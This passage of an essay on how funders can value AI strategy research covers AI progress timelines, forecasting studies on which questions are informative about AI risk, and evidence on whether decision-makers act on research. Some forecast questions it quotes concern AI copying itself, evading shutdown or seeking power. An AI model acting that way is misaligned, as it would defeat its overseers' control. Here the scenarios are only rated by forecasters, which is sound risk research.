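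Doubling the pace of research would cut the five-year guess for strategy research to two and a half years, if that guess assumed the old pace and strategy sped up as much as well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation could put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Someone who accepts that extrapolation might want to postpone almost all research.

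But the redundancy discount applies only if AI can do the research before the decision it would inform, and faster AI progress brings many of those decisions forward too. Suppose that at the old pace, a decision about superintelligence was six years away and good strategy research by AI was five years away. If the technology advances twice as fast but progress toward AI that can do this research speeds up by only a quarter, the decision comes in three years and the research in four, a year too late. Faster progress would then be a reason to do more of the research now.

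### From well-specified tasks to strategy

There are good reasons to expect such a lag. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers. In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum comments, Ord argues that this works only for abilities that have checkable results and that companies care enough about to train. Benchmark scores are therefore a weaker guide than they used to be to other abilities. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a treaty campaign would have worked better than a licensing campaign. Strategy researchers often can't check their conclusions against reality either, so they can supply few correct answers for training a model.

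Some evidence on judgement is more encouraging. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing what to try next is closer to strategy than writing code, although AI researchers usually find out within days or weeks whether they chose well.

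The length of task that AI can complete reliably has also been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. At the four-month rate, AI would need two years to go from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take 64 working days, or about three months. At the seven-month rate, it would need three and a half years. Most of the evidence for these trends comes from tasks with clear answers, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

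AI will probably take over parts of strategy research before it can do all of it. It can already help with literature reviews and calculations, but the remaining work limits the gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes this point about programming, where faster coding can raise output only up to a limit if the other work is a strict bottleneck. If strategy researchers spend half their time choosing questions, judging drafts and talking to decision-makers, and AI does the other half instantly, their output only doubles. With logarithmic returns, today's work would keep a third of its value if twice as much work followed it, and 1% if a hundred times as much did.

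A funder could test this by asking an AI system to redo strategy memos that the funder paid for but never published, using only information from before each memo's date. Staff who hadn't seen the originals would compare the two versions without knowing which was which. If they preferred the AI version for questions about law but not for questions about power, the funder could raise its estimate of *q* for the legal questions and keep paying people to work on the questions about power.

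## Expert forecasts of which questions are informative about AI risk

Before paying for research, a funder could ask well-informed people which answers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in two studies of AI risk, asking people how their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would change if they knew the answers to narrower questions, most of them about events in the next few years.

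### Scoring a question

The institute calculates a question's score for one forecaster as follows:

1. Ask for the chance of catastrophe, the chance that the answer is yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it is.
2. Work out the chance of catastrophe if the answer is no, which follows from the other three numbers.
3. Measure how far each answer would move the forecaster's estimate, and average the two, weighting each by its probability.
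4. Divide by the most that any question could give, which is the expected movement from learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

The third step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A move from *p* to *q* counts as

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would then raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate after a no must therefore be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. A yes moves her by 0.01835 and a no by 0.00615, so her expected movement is

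0.35 × 0.01835 + 0.65 × 0.00615 ≈ 0.0104

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give the maximum, 0.2 × ln 5 + 0.8 × ln 1.25 ≈ 0.5004. The question scores 0.0104 / 0.5004, or about 2.1% of the maximum. Even the best questions typically score close to this for people as worried as Alice.

### The conditional trees study

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, generalists with unusually good records of prediction, to find informative questions. In about an hour, each interviewee named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction. Most interviews followed one path towards extinction through several dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned the results into 75 precise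 questions.

Eight superforecasters then rated the questions, spending about a minute on each, and later spent about 20 minutes on each question on a shortlist. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

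Eleven experts who were worried about AI risk rated a few questions each. The highest scorers in each group were quite different:

| Event | Average score, superforecasters | Average score, experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
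| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high and the signs on safety are bad | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The ninefold difference probably overstates what the interviews added. The researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity, but shortlisted the interview questions partly by how informative the same superforecasters had found them in the one-minute round. They also included two interview questions picked at random from the low-rated half, which the superforecasters scored at 0.26% and 0.02% on average, no better than the best platform question at 0.28%. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from writing many questions and discarding most of them, which a funder could do without conducting 24 interviews.

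To save the experts' time, the researchers asked colleagues who knew the experts' views to filter the questions. The colleagues' ratings were a poor guide, and one of the two questions picked at random ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

With so few respondents, one person can also determine a ranking. One superforecaster saw only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut people out of their bank accounts and elections by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. Half of this person's total risk therefore came from futures in which the event happens, which gives a score of 25%. Without this person, the group's average for the question falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The superforecasters' top question also ranks first because of one person's strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because a lone dissenter among eight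 people may represent a real faction in a larger group.

The experts found questions about 2050 to 2070 much more informative than questions about 2030, with average scores of 5.9% and 0.63%. The score ignores when a question will resolve, so the top-ranked question could resolve decades too late for a funder that expects to make its most important decisions within five years. Research might provide part of the answer earlier, but the score applies to the whole answer.

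### Sceptics and worriers

The institute ran its other study, the adversarial collaboration, in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31. Participants also proposed questions, nearly all resolving by 2030, whose answers might change their minds.

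The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4's release, not to anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

For a typical participant, the most informative question scored 5% among the concerned and 10% among the sceptics. Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. Participants didn't expect the answers to these two questions to affect their views on catastrophe, though both are popular subjects for research and commentary and there may be good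 reasons to study them.

The top question on each side was whether people they trusted would change their minds. Sceptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate of AI risk would reach 5% by 2030, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. These questions are informative because the answers would reflect whatever evidence had persuaded those people, so a funder can't use the questions to decide what to study.

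Part of the disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Questions that resolve by 2030 could do little to settle that difference.

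### Would the answer narrow the disagreement?

The institute's "value of discrimination" measures how much closer a question would bring two people's estimates. The calculation starts with the gap between their estimates, measured by what each would gain from adopting the other's view if the other were right. It then subtracts the average of the gaps that would remain after a yes and after a no. Because the two people may disagree about how likely a yes is, the average is weighted using a compromise between their probabilities (the geometric mean of their odds). A negative result means that the answer would probably drive them further apart.

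The question that did best on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
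| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise chance of a yes is about 22%. The expected gap shrinks by 5.35% on the institute's logarithmic scale. In percentage points, it falls by about one point, from 22.7 to 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6. A yes would widen the gap to 30.3 points. The pair's forecasts move closer only if the evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

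Even this small improvement depends on their disagreement about how likely a yes is. If the chance is 31.5%, as Yael believes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because people can't expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average. If it is 15%, as Blake believes, the gap shrinks by 1.8 points. In general, if two people agree on how likely each answer is, they can't expect the answer to reduce the gap between them in percentage points. Research meant to settle a dispute should therefore start with events to which the two sides give very different probabilities.

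The change of heart among alignment researchers would have the opposite effect. For the median pair, it would widen the disagreement by about 10%, because many sceptics wouldn't update on it at all. This doesn't make the question a bad one for a concerned funder, who may care more about its own decision than about agreeing with sceptics. (A sponsor who wants to persuade the sceptics would need a different question.)

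### Informative answers that change nothing

All of these scores measure changes in belief about catastrophe, but a change in belief may not change how resources are allocated. One sceptic in the collaboration thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. For anyone who agrees, even closing most of the gap between the two groups would not change policy.

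Suppose a foundation with a credence of 0.2 in catastrophe is considering an emergency programme. The programme would gain 400 units if AI is heading for catastrophe and lose 100 if it isn't, so the decision threshold is 100/500 = 0.2, exactly where the foundation stands. Question A will move the foundation's credence to 0.21 or 0.19, with equal probability. After the first answer, the programme is worth

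0.21 × 400 − 0.79 × 100 = 5

and after the second, the foundation declines it. The answer is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 units, nearly as much as the 80% study of the briefings. But Question A scores only 0.06% of the maximum, which would put it near the bottom of the superforecasters' list.

Question B has a one-in-three chance of raising the same credence to 0.4, and otherwise lowers it to 0.1. It scores 11.9%, nearly twice as much as the superforecasters' best question. Suppose a second funder, also starting at 0.2, has a programme that would gain 950 or lose 50. This funder will fund the programme if its credence is above 0.05, which it will be after either answer, so Question B has no decision value for this funder.

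The two measures diverge most for small updates. Halving a small update cuts the score to about a quarter, but only halves the decision value for a funder exactly at its threshold. A list ranked by score will therefore tend to leave out modest findings that would change a close decision.

The score measures decision value for a funder that divides its money between preparing for a catastrophe and preparing for a future without one, if returns are logarithmic in each case. For that funder, the most informative question is also the most valuable, because the formula for the size of an update is the same one that gave the gain from correcting a budget split between early and late AI. For other funders, the survey would have to collect more information, such as how respondents would divide a fixed budget after each answer.

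### Do people update as they predict?

The scores also assume that people know how they would react to events that haven't happened. Respondents' first answers were often inconsistent. For example, someone might put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, but also give an event a 10% chance and say that the risk would be 5% if it happened. Those last two answers imply a total risk of at least 0.5%. The survey had to prompt people to fix inconsistencies like this.

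More thought could even change whether an event raised or lowered the forecast risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would happen to the risk of existential catastrophe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. The concerned group's median forecast started at 25%. Given such disasters, it rose to 37% in ten-minute forecasts but fell to 17% in one-hour forecasts on the same question.

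The experts in the other study had nearly doubled their estimates, on average, for a future in which AI shuts people out of bank accounts and elections. Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024), the same researchers under their forum names, posted a summary of *Conditional Trees*. A reader asked why such a warning wouldn't frighten governments into acting. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that only four to six experts had rated each question and that the type of disaster might matter. If the direction of an update depends on the wording or on who answers, a funder shouldn't put much weight on its exact size.

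The average risk estimate among superforecasters in the conditional trees study rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up survey the next spring. Two of the seven who took part had roughly quadrupled their estimates, and the other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the increase came from the news or from the exercise of thinking through scenarios. If it came from the exercise, asking forecasters what would change their estimates can affect the estimates themselves.

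Some forecasters may also misjudge how likely the events are, which affects every score. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, a partly machine-written profile, reports that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters' low ratings of questions about AI capabilities may therefore deserve less trust than their general record suggests, although good forecasts of AI progress don't guarantee good forecasts of extinction.

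The collaboration's questions could provide a test as they resolve. One was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem. In 2023 the median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Neither group expected it to matter much. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't.

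Researchers could ask the same 22 people for new estimates after a question resolves yes, to see whether their views moved as little as they predicted. But so much else has happened in AI since 2023 that it would be hard to attribute any change to one answer. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again as questions resolve from 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series of ten questions based on the study, could provide larger samples before then. Questions that resolve within a few months would be a better test, because researchers could ask for estimates just before and just after each answer, leaving less time for other events to affect them.

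## Evidence on whether decision-makers act on research

So far the adoption probability has been a guess. The foundation in the running example acts on bad news 30% of the time, and Rethink Priorities' model of research that influences funders uses the same figure in one of its examples. Economists have measured adoption in a few settings, mostly in governments. There are also some records of what AI funders did with research they paid for or invited.

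### A session for Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the larger one, the researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session at a convention in Brasília. A presenter described studies in which reminder letters got more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending such letters.

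In the control group, 32% of municipalities were already using the letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points. If about 68% of the mayors who attended would not otherwise have used the letters, the session changed the decisions of roughly 15% of that group. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation changed the decisions of about 6% of the invited mayors who would not otherwise have used the letters. A researcher who plans to send a report to many funders should probably use the lower figure, since some of them won't read it.

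Something other than the evidence may have persuaded the mayors. Some may have been hearing of the letters for the first time, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. Hjort and colleagues also considered whether the session had simply reminded mayors to care about unpaid taxes, but they found no increase in the use of another common policy for collecting them.

In the other experiment, 764 officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and could then buy the result of a real trial with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. They were willing to pay about $36 on average. In the first round, those who saw a result moved their estimates about 37% of the way towards it. An official who expected an effect of 0.5 and read that the trial found 0.2 would therefore end up at about 0.39, and would still keep the programme if they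 would drop it only below 0.3.

Officials varied a lot around these averages. Hjort and colleagues found that 28% didn't update at all and 15% moved in the wrong direction, although coarse rounding of the answers may explain part of this. Officials gave larger trials more weight, but not nearly enough. They gave a trial in Colombia 1.8 times as much weight, relative to their earlier opinion, as a much smaller one in Jamaica, while a rough calculation suggests they should have given it 11 times as much.

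### Trials that cities ran themselves

Decision-makers do not always act on evidence, even when it comes from their own organisation. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up all 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a "nudge", a small change to a letter or email meant to get residents to, for example, pay a bill on time. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested nudge in 27% of cases.

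| Feature of the trial | Adopted if yes | Adopted if no |
|---|---|---|
| It changed a message the city was already sending | 67% | 12% |
| The city's contact person still worked there | 33% | 19% |
| The city was one of the larger ones | 32% | 22% |

The strength of the evidence predicted adoption much less well. Cities adopted 30% of the nudges that had a positive and statistically significant effect, 25% of those with a positive but insignificant effect, and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse. Adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest, but with so few trials, that difference could be due to chance.

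DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap between 67% adoption for old messages and 12% for new ones mainly to organisational inertia. If a city already sends a letter every year, someone only has to change the wording. If it first sent the letter in the trial, nobody has the job of sending it again. The gap was about as large for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and it also appeared between trials within the same city. Researchers and nudge-unit staff forecast an overall adoption rate of 32%, which was fairly accurate, but they expected a gap of only 11 points between old and new messages.

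The cities got about a third of the improvement they would have gained by adopting every nudge that worked. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help most, the employees wanted their leaders to make the change a priority, and stronger evidence came near the bottom of the list.

For value-of-information models, the small difference between 25% and 30% matters more than the overall rate of 27%, because it shows how far the findings affected the choice. Suppose the foundation treated the 80% study of the briefings as these cities treated their trials, funding the programme 30% of the time after a favourable finding and 25% of the time after an unfavourable one. Its expected value would be

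0.3 × 3.84 − 0.25 × 2.64 ≈ 0.49

If the funder ignored the study and funded the programme just as often but at random, it would get 0.33, so the findings are worth about 0.16. Multiplying the study's full value of 2.64 by a 30% adoption probability gives 0.79, five times as much. Estimating adoption by counting how many recommendations a funder followed can lead to this overestimate, because the funder might have done the same things whatever the research found.

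### Good news and bad news

A study of the briefings is valuable only if it brings bad news, since the foundation would fund them by default. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, give some reason to think that bad news has less effect than it should. They surveyed policymakers, aid-agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants described the range of effects they expected from a development programme, saw new results, and then revised the range. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the results and their margins of error.

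Vivalt and Coville found that people updated more on results that were better than they expected, and gave too little weight to the margins of error. By the end, they could expect almost 10% more from a programme than an ideal Bayesian with the same starting beliefs. Their 95% ranges were 31% too narrow. Policymakers started out more confident than researchers, despite knowing the programmes less well, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how biased their updates were. Hiring researchers as grantmakers might therefore not remove these biases.

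Overconfidence also makes further research look less valuable. In the earlier choice between grants A and B, perfect information was worth 0.79. A funder whose range is 31% too narrow would use a standard deviation of 2.76 instead of 4 and value the same information at about 0.38.

The evidence is mixed on whether decision-makers respond differently to good and bad news, since Hjort and colleagues found no such difference among Brazilian officials. Presentation may also matter. Vivalt and Coville found that people paid more attention to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent margins of error. A report on AI takeoff usually has no sample, so this finding is hard to apply there.

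### Would these rates hold for AI strategy?

The US cities had few reasons not to adopt the nudges. A nudge cost little, city staff had helped to design it, the evidence came from the city's own residents, and any political objections had come up before the trial began. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap, simple and well tested. Their study leaves open whether information would have as much effect on the adoption of expensive or difficult policies.

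AI strategy research is usually very different. It might advise a foundation to close a programme and upset its grantees, or to enter a field in which nobody has a record of success. The evidence is often a long argument that the foundation can't test. These differences suggest an adoption probability below 27%. On the other hand, a persuaded grantmaker can sometimes move millions of dollars without a city council's approval, and some funders commission research because they are already unsure what to do.

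Evidence from other settings doesn't narrow the range much, so assuming an adoption rate of 10% to 60% for a funder still looks reasonable. DellaVigna and colleagues list earlier studies in which 14% of Pakistani soccer-ball makers adopted a more efficient method, 24% of 41 projects backed by the US aid agency reached over a million people, and China extended 54% of 633 regional policy experiments to the whole country. These studies define adoption differently, so their average would mean little.

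The effect of existing processes seems more likely to carry over to AI strategy than any particular rate. Staff running a grant round that is already scheduled can adopt new criteria recommended in a report, whereas a new programme first needs staff and a budget. The US aid agency's project showed a similar pattern, with more scaling through established distribution channels. DellaVigna and colleagues' reanalysis of the Brazilian data also suggests that the session was more persuasive among municipalities that were already sending taxpayers some kind of message. This is a problem for research that looks for options nobody has considered, because its best findings will often be ones that no existing process can put into practice.

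### The Future Fund's price list

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the FTX Foundation that worked on the long-term future, offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. The announcement gave the credences of Beckstead, then on the fund's staff, and the size of change that would earn a prize:

| Claim | Credence | $500,000 for reaching | $1.5 million for going beyond |
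|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | 3% or 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | 3% or 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

Very few funders have published anything this close to a decision threshold. The fund wanted large changes because they would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise, which agrees with Cook's finding that small updates about timelines are worth little. It said the answers could change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". But it didn't say which grants it would make or cancel at 7% or 45%, so an entrant couldn't tell whether its decisions would change at those points.

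Meeting the thresholds requires strong but not extraordinary evidence. To raise a credence from 20% to 45%, a finding has to be about 3.3 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2043 as if it doesn't. A favourable result from the 80% study of the briefings is 4 times as likely if they help as if they don't, so a study of that quality would have been enough to reach 45%. To raise the credence from 20% to 75%, the finding would have to be 12 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2043.

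As a price for information, $500,000 looks low. Suppose the fund had $300 million to divide between preparing for AGI before 2043 and preparing for later arrival, with logarithmic returns in each case. By the formula for correcting a split budget, moving from 20% to a correct 45% would be worth as much as a 17% larger budget, or about $52 million. Moving to a correct 10% would be worth about $11 million. (A buyer has no reason to offer everything that information is worth, and the fund was also testing whether prizes work.)

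However, the prize paid entrants for persuading the fund, whether or not the new credence was correct. In the same model, moving to 45% when 20% was right would lose as much as cutting the budget by 13%. The fund would therefore gain from such changes only if at least slightly under half of them were correct. It arranged for a panel of superforecasters to look for deserving entries it had wrongly rejected, which protected entrants if the fund was too stubborn. The panel did not protect the fund from being persuaded by a mistaken argument.

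The experiment was never completed. After FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned, Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. The price list shows what one funder said it would pay for, but not how often research can change a funder's views that much.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, took up the idea within weeks. Schukraft (2022) announced in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that work written since late September would be eligible, so entrants to the Future Fund's competition could submit what they had already written. The contest opened in March 2023 with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Entries had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the risk of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

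In Open Philanthropy (2023), an essay could win by changing a judge's central estimate, changing the shape of the judge's uncertainty, or clarifying what to study next. The contest set no thresholds. In the later rounds, changes in judges' beliefs counted for 67% of the score and clearer concepts for 33%.

The judges' starting credences, which may be the most informative part of the contest, ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, the same two points at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. For catastrophe they ranged from about 5% to about 50%, wider than the Future Fund's thresholds. Two colleagues at one funder could therefore disagree by more than the change another funder had called major. The first funder might have learned a lot by asking which of its grants the colleague at 10% and the colleague at 45% would each have made. If they chose the same ones, an essay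 that moved either to the other's view would have had little decision value.

The 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries. At least four of the six winning entries listed in Schukraft (2023) argue for a lower risk from advanced AI or a later arrival. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament on existential risk, calling the tournament the "best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

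The announcement doesn't report that any judge's credence changed, or that Open Philanthropy made, cancelled or resized any grant as a result. Given the scoring rule, some essays probably changed some judges' credences. But Schukraft says the judges liked some entries for their crisp arguments even though they rejected the conclusions, so winning doesn't show that an essay persuaded anyone. Open Philanthropy could easily have measured any change by asking each judge for a credence before and after reading the finalists.

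In December 2022, GiveWell announced the winners of its Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates (GiveWell 2022). It expected one winning entry to change its estimate for a water chlorination programme by very roughly 5% to 10%. It thought the entries might shift money between programmes but probably wouldn't change which programmes it recommended. These were forecasts that readers could check later.

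Research inside a funder can sometimes have a larger effect. Coefficient Giving revised how it compares its own units of good with GiveWell's, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% more favourable. It gave this as the more important of two reasons for now expecting GiveWell's marginal opportunities to be about as good as its own after a further round of funding. The revision fed into a regular decision about how much to give GiveWell, which is consistent with the US evidence on existing processes.

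Contests can also fail to change their judges' minds, as the organisers of the 2026 competition on cluelessness openly reported.

### What has funding for forecasting achieved?

In 2026 a successful amateur forecaster argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without making demonstrably better decisions. The essay contends that forecasting has produced only platforms, tournaments and a feeling of being productive, while other campaigns have got hens out of cages and malaria charities have saved lives. It accepts that the first grants may have been worth the risk, but argues that a funder who makes risky grants has to stop funding the ones that don't work.

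In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the institute's work has affected AI companies' safety policies and that the institute has advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. The chief executive also conceded that the impact has been "far from the dream" and that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and suggested comparing the institute with think tanks, whose effects are just as hard to measure.

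One of the reply's examples can be checked publicly. The institute's 2022 tournament found that people who disagreed about AI risk broadly agreed on how fast AI would improve on the benchmarks of the time, so those benchmarks couldn't settle their disagreement. According to the reply, this finding partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for harder benchmarks, on which AI agents attempt realistic tasks. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals does cite the tournament for this point. The call closed in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants.

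This is probably the best public evidence linking a study of disagreement about AI to a set of grants, but it doesn't show what the study was worth. The same call cites many other critics of existing benchmarks, and GPT-4 had made the problem fairly obvious by then. If the new grants did 30% more good than the ones they replaced, the study was worth $750,000 if 10% of that improvement was due to it, or $75,000 if 1% was. Open Philanthropy also considered whether better benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, and judged that the benefits were greater.

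Commenters on both sides asked whether the forecasts' influence was good or bad. One thought that AI companies' safety policies were poor with or without forecasts, and worried that advice from superforecasters, who gave human extinction from AI a probability of only about 1% in the tournament, might have made the policies worse. The institute's chief executive answered that its work on those policies had mostly been about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists had so far tended to agree.

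Eva Vivalt, who also works on a forecasting platform, proposed pooling the confidential cases and roughly estimating, for each organisation, what share of its spending the forecasts inform and how much they improve that spending. She could think of interested organisations that together spend over $100 billion a year, though she expected most to do nothing substantive with forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1% better, the gain would be $10 million a year, and $100 million of funding would take ten years to recover. The critic distrusted estimates that multiply a small percentage by a big number, and both percentages here are invented. Vivalt knew of no randomised trial on the question but was working on one.

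A defender of forecasting in *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?* pointed out that anyone who dismisses it because it shifts decisions by only 1% or 2% should be equally sceptical of most research funding. This demand for consistency is fair, but it could also justify funding less research of other kinds.

The main funder, Coefficient Giving, had already made its Forecasting Fund inactive, on March 30, 2026. It continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for AI. In its notice, Coefficient Giving doesn't say that forecasting had failed, or whether any study of forecasting's impact led to the change.

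### A fund that follows its own model

Rethink Priorities launched a pooled fund called the Cross-Cause Fund in 2026. It uses a model to divide donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, which avoids the problem of getting decision-makers to act on research.

The model first estimates the effect of each fund's next dollar in six future periods and under eight attitudes to risk. It then scores the funds under 14 worldviews, which differ, for example, in how much weight they give to animals and the far future. Finally, it combines the scores using Rethink Priorities' credences in the worldviews to produce a recommended split. The published split, dated May 18, 2026, assumes a budget of $200 million.

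For money in the pool, the adoption probability should be close to 100%. But the allocation depends on judgment as well as research. Somebody has to choose the worldviews and the credences, and Rethink Priorities describes the split as its "best all-things-considered judgment". In reply to a reader, Rethink Priorities agreed that the results can be very sensitive to whether effects more than 500 years away get a little weight or none. It said that using several worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight, reduces the problem.

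The fund could still produce unusually good evidence. Rethink Priorities says it is tracking every update to the model. If it records the split before and after each revision, along with the study that prompted it, anyone can calculate how much money the study moved. For example, if the pool takes in $2 million a year and a new estimate shifts 5 percentage points of it, the study has moved $100,000 a year. If the new use is 30% better, the study is worth $30,000 a year. Using the assumed budget of $200 million instead of the actual pool would make the same study look 100 times as valuable.

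This will provide little information about AI strategy for now, because the model is used to choose between funds, and each fund chooses its own projects. Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from the EA Animal Welfare Fund and Coefficient Giving, among others, and that one of its staff advises the Animal Welfare Fund. Such links are common in a small field, and they make outside checks on the model more valuable.

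### How far to trust the records

Most of what is known about how research affects AI funding comes from people who did the research or paid for it. The Brazilian experiment suggests how misleading such accounts could be. If the mayors who attended the session were otherwise like the control group, about 42% of them were using reminder letters by the end, but about 32% would have been using them anyway. A survey of those mayors alone might have credited the session with all 42 percentage points, when its effect was about 10. A research group that counts every funder who now agrees with its report risks the same error, and usually has no control group to correct it.

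The US study avoids selection bias because it covers every trial the unit ran. A list of only the 20 adopted nudges would have looked like a solid record of influence, but without the other 53, no one could have found that adoption depended so little on the results. No AI strategy organisation seems to have published a comparable list of all its reports, with the decision each was meant to inform and what happened next.

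Other biases make research look less influential than it is. Confidential advice may have the most influence and the least public evidence, and a report that prevents a bad grant leaves no visible result. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has shown its funders its private cases and asked them to judge the value of those cases. Funders can judge some things that outsiders can't, but a funder that has already supported the work is also judging its own decision.

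A funder could get better evidence from its next few commissions with little extra work. Before a report arrives, the programme officer would write down the planned grant, a credence on the main question and the grant they would make under each possible conclusion. A colleague would keep the note and, a year later, compare it with the grant actually made. These notes would include the reports that changed nothing, but ten of them wouldn't give a precise adoption probability. If a funder with a true adoption rate of 30% received ten reports that called for a change, it would act on none of them about 3% of the time and on five or more about 15% of the time.
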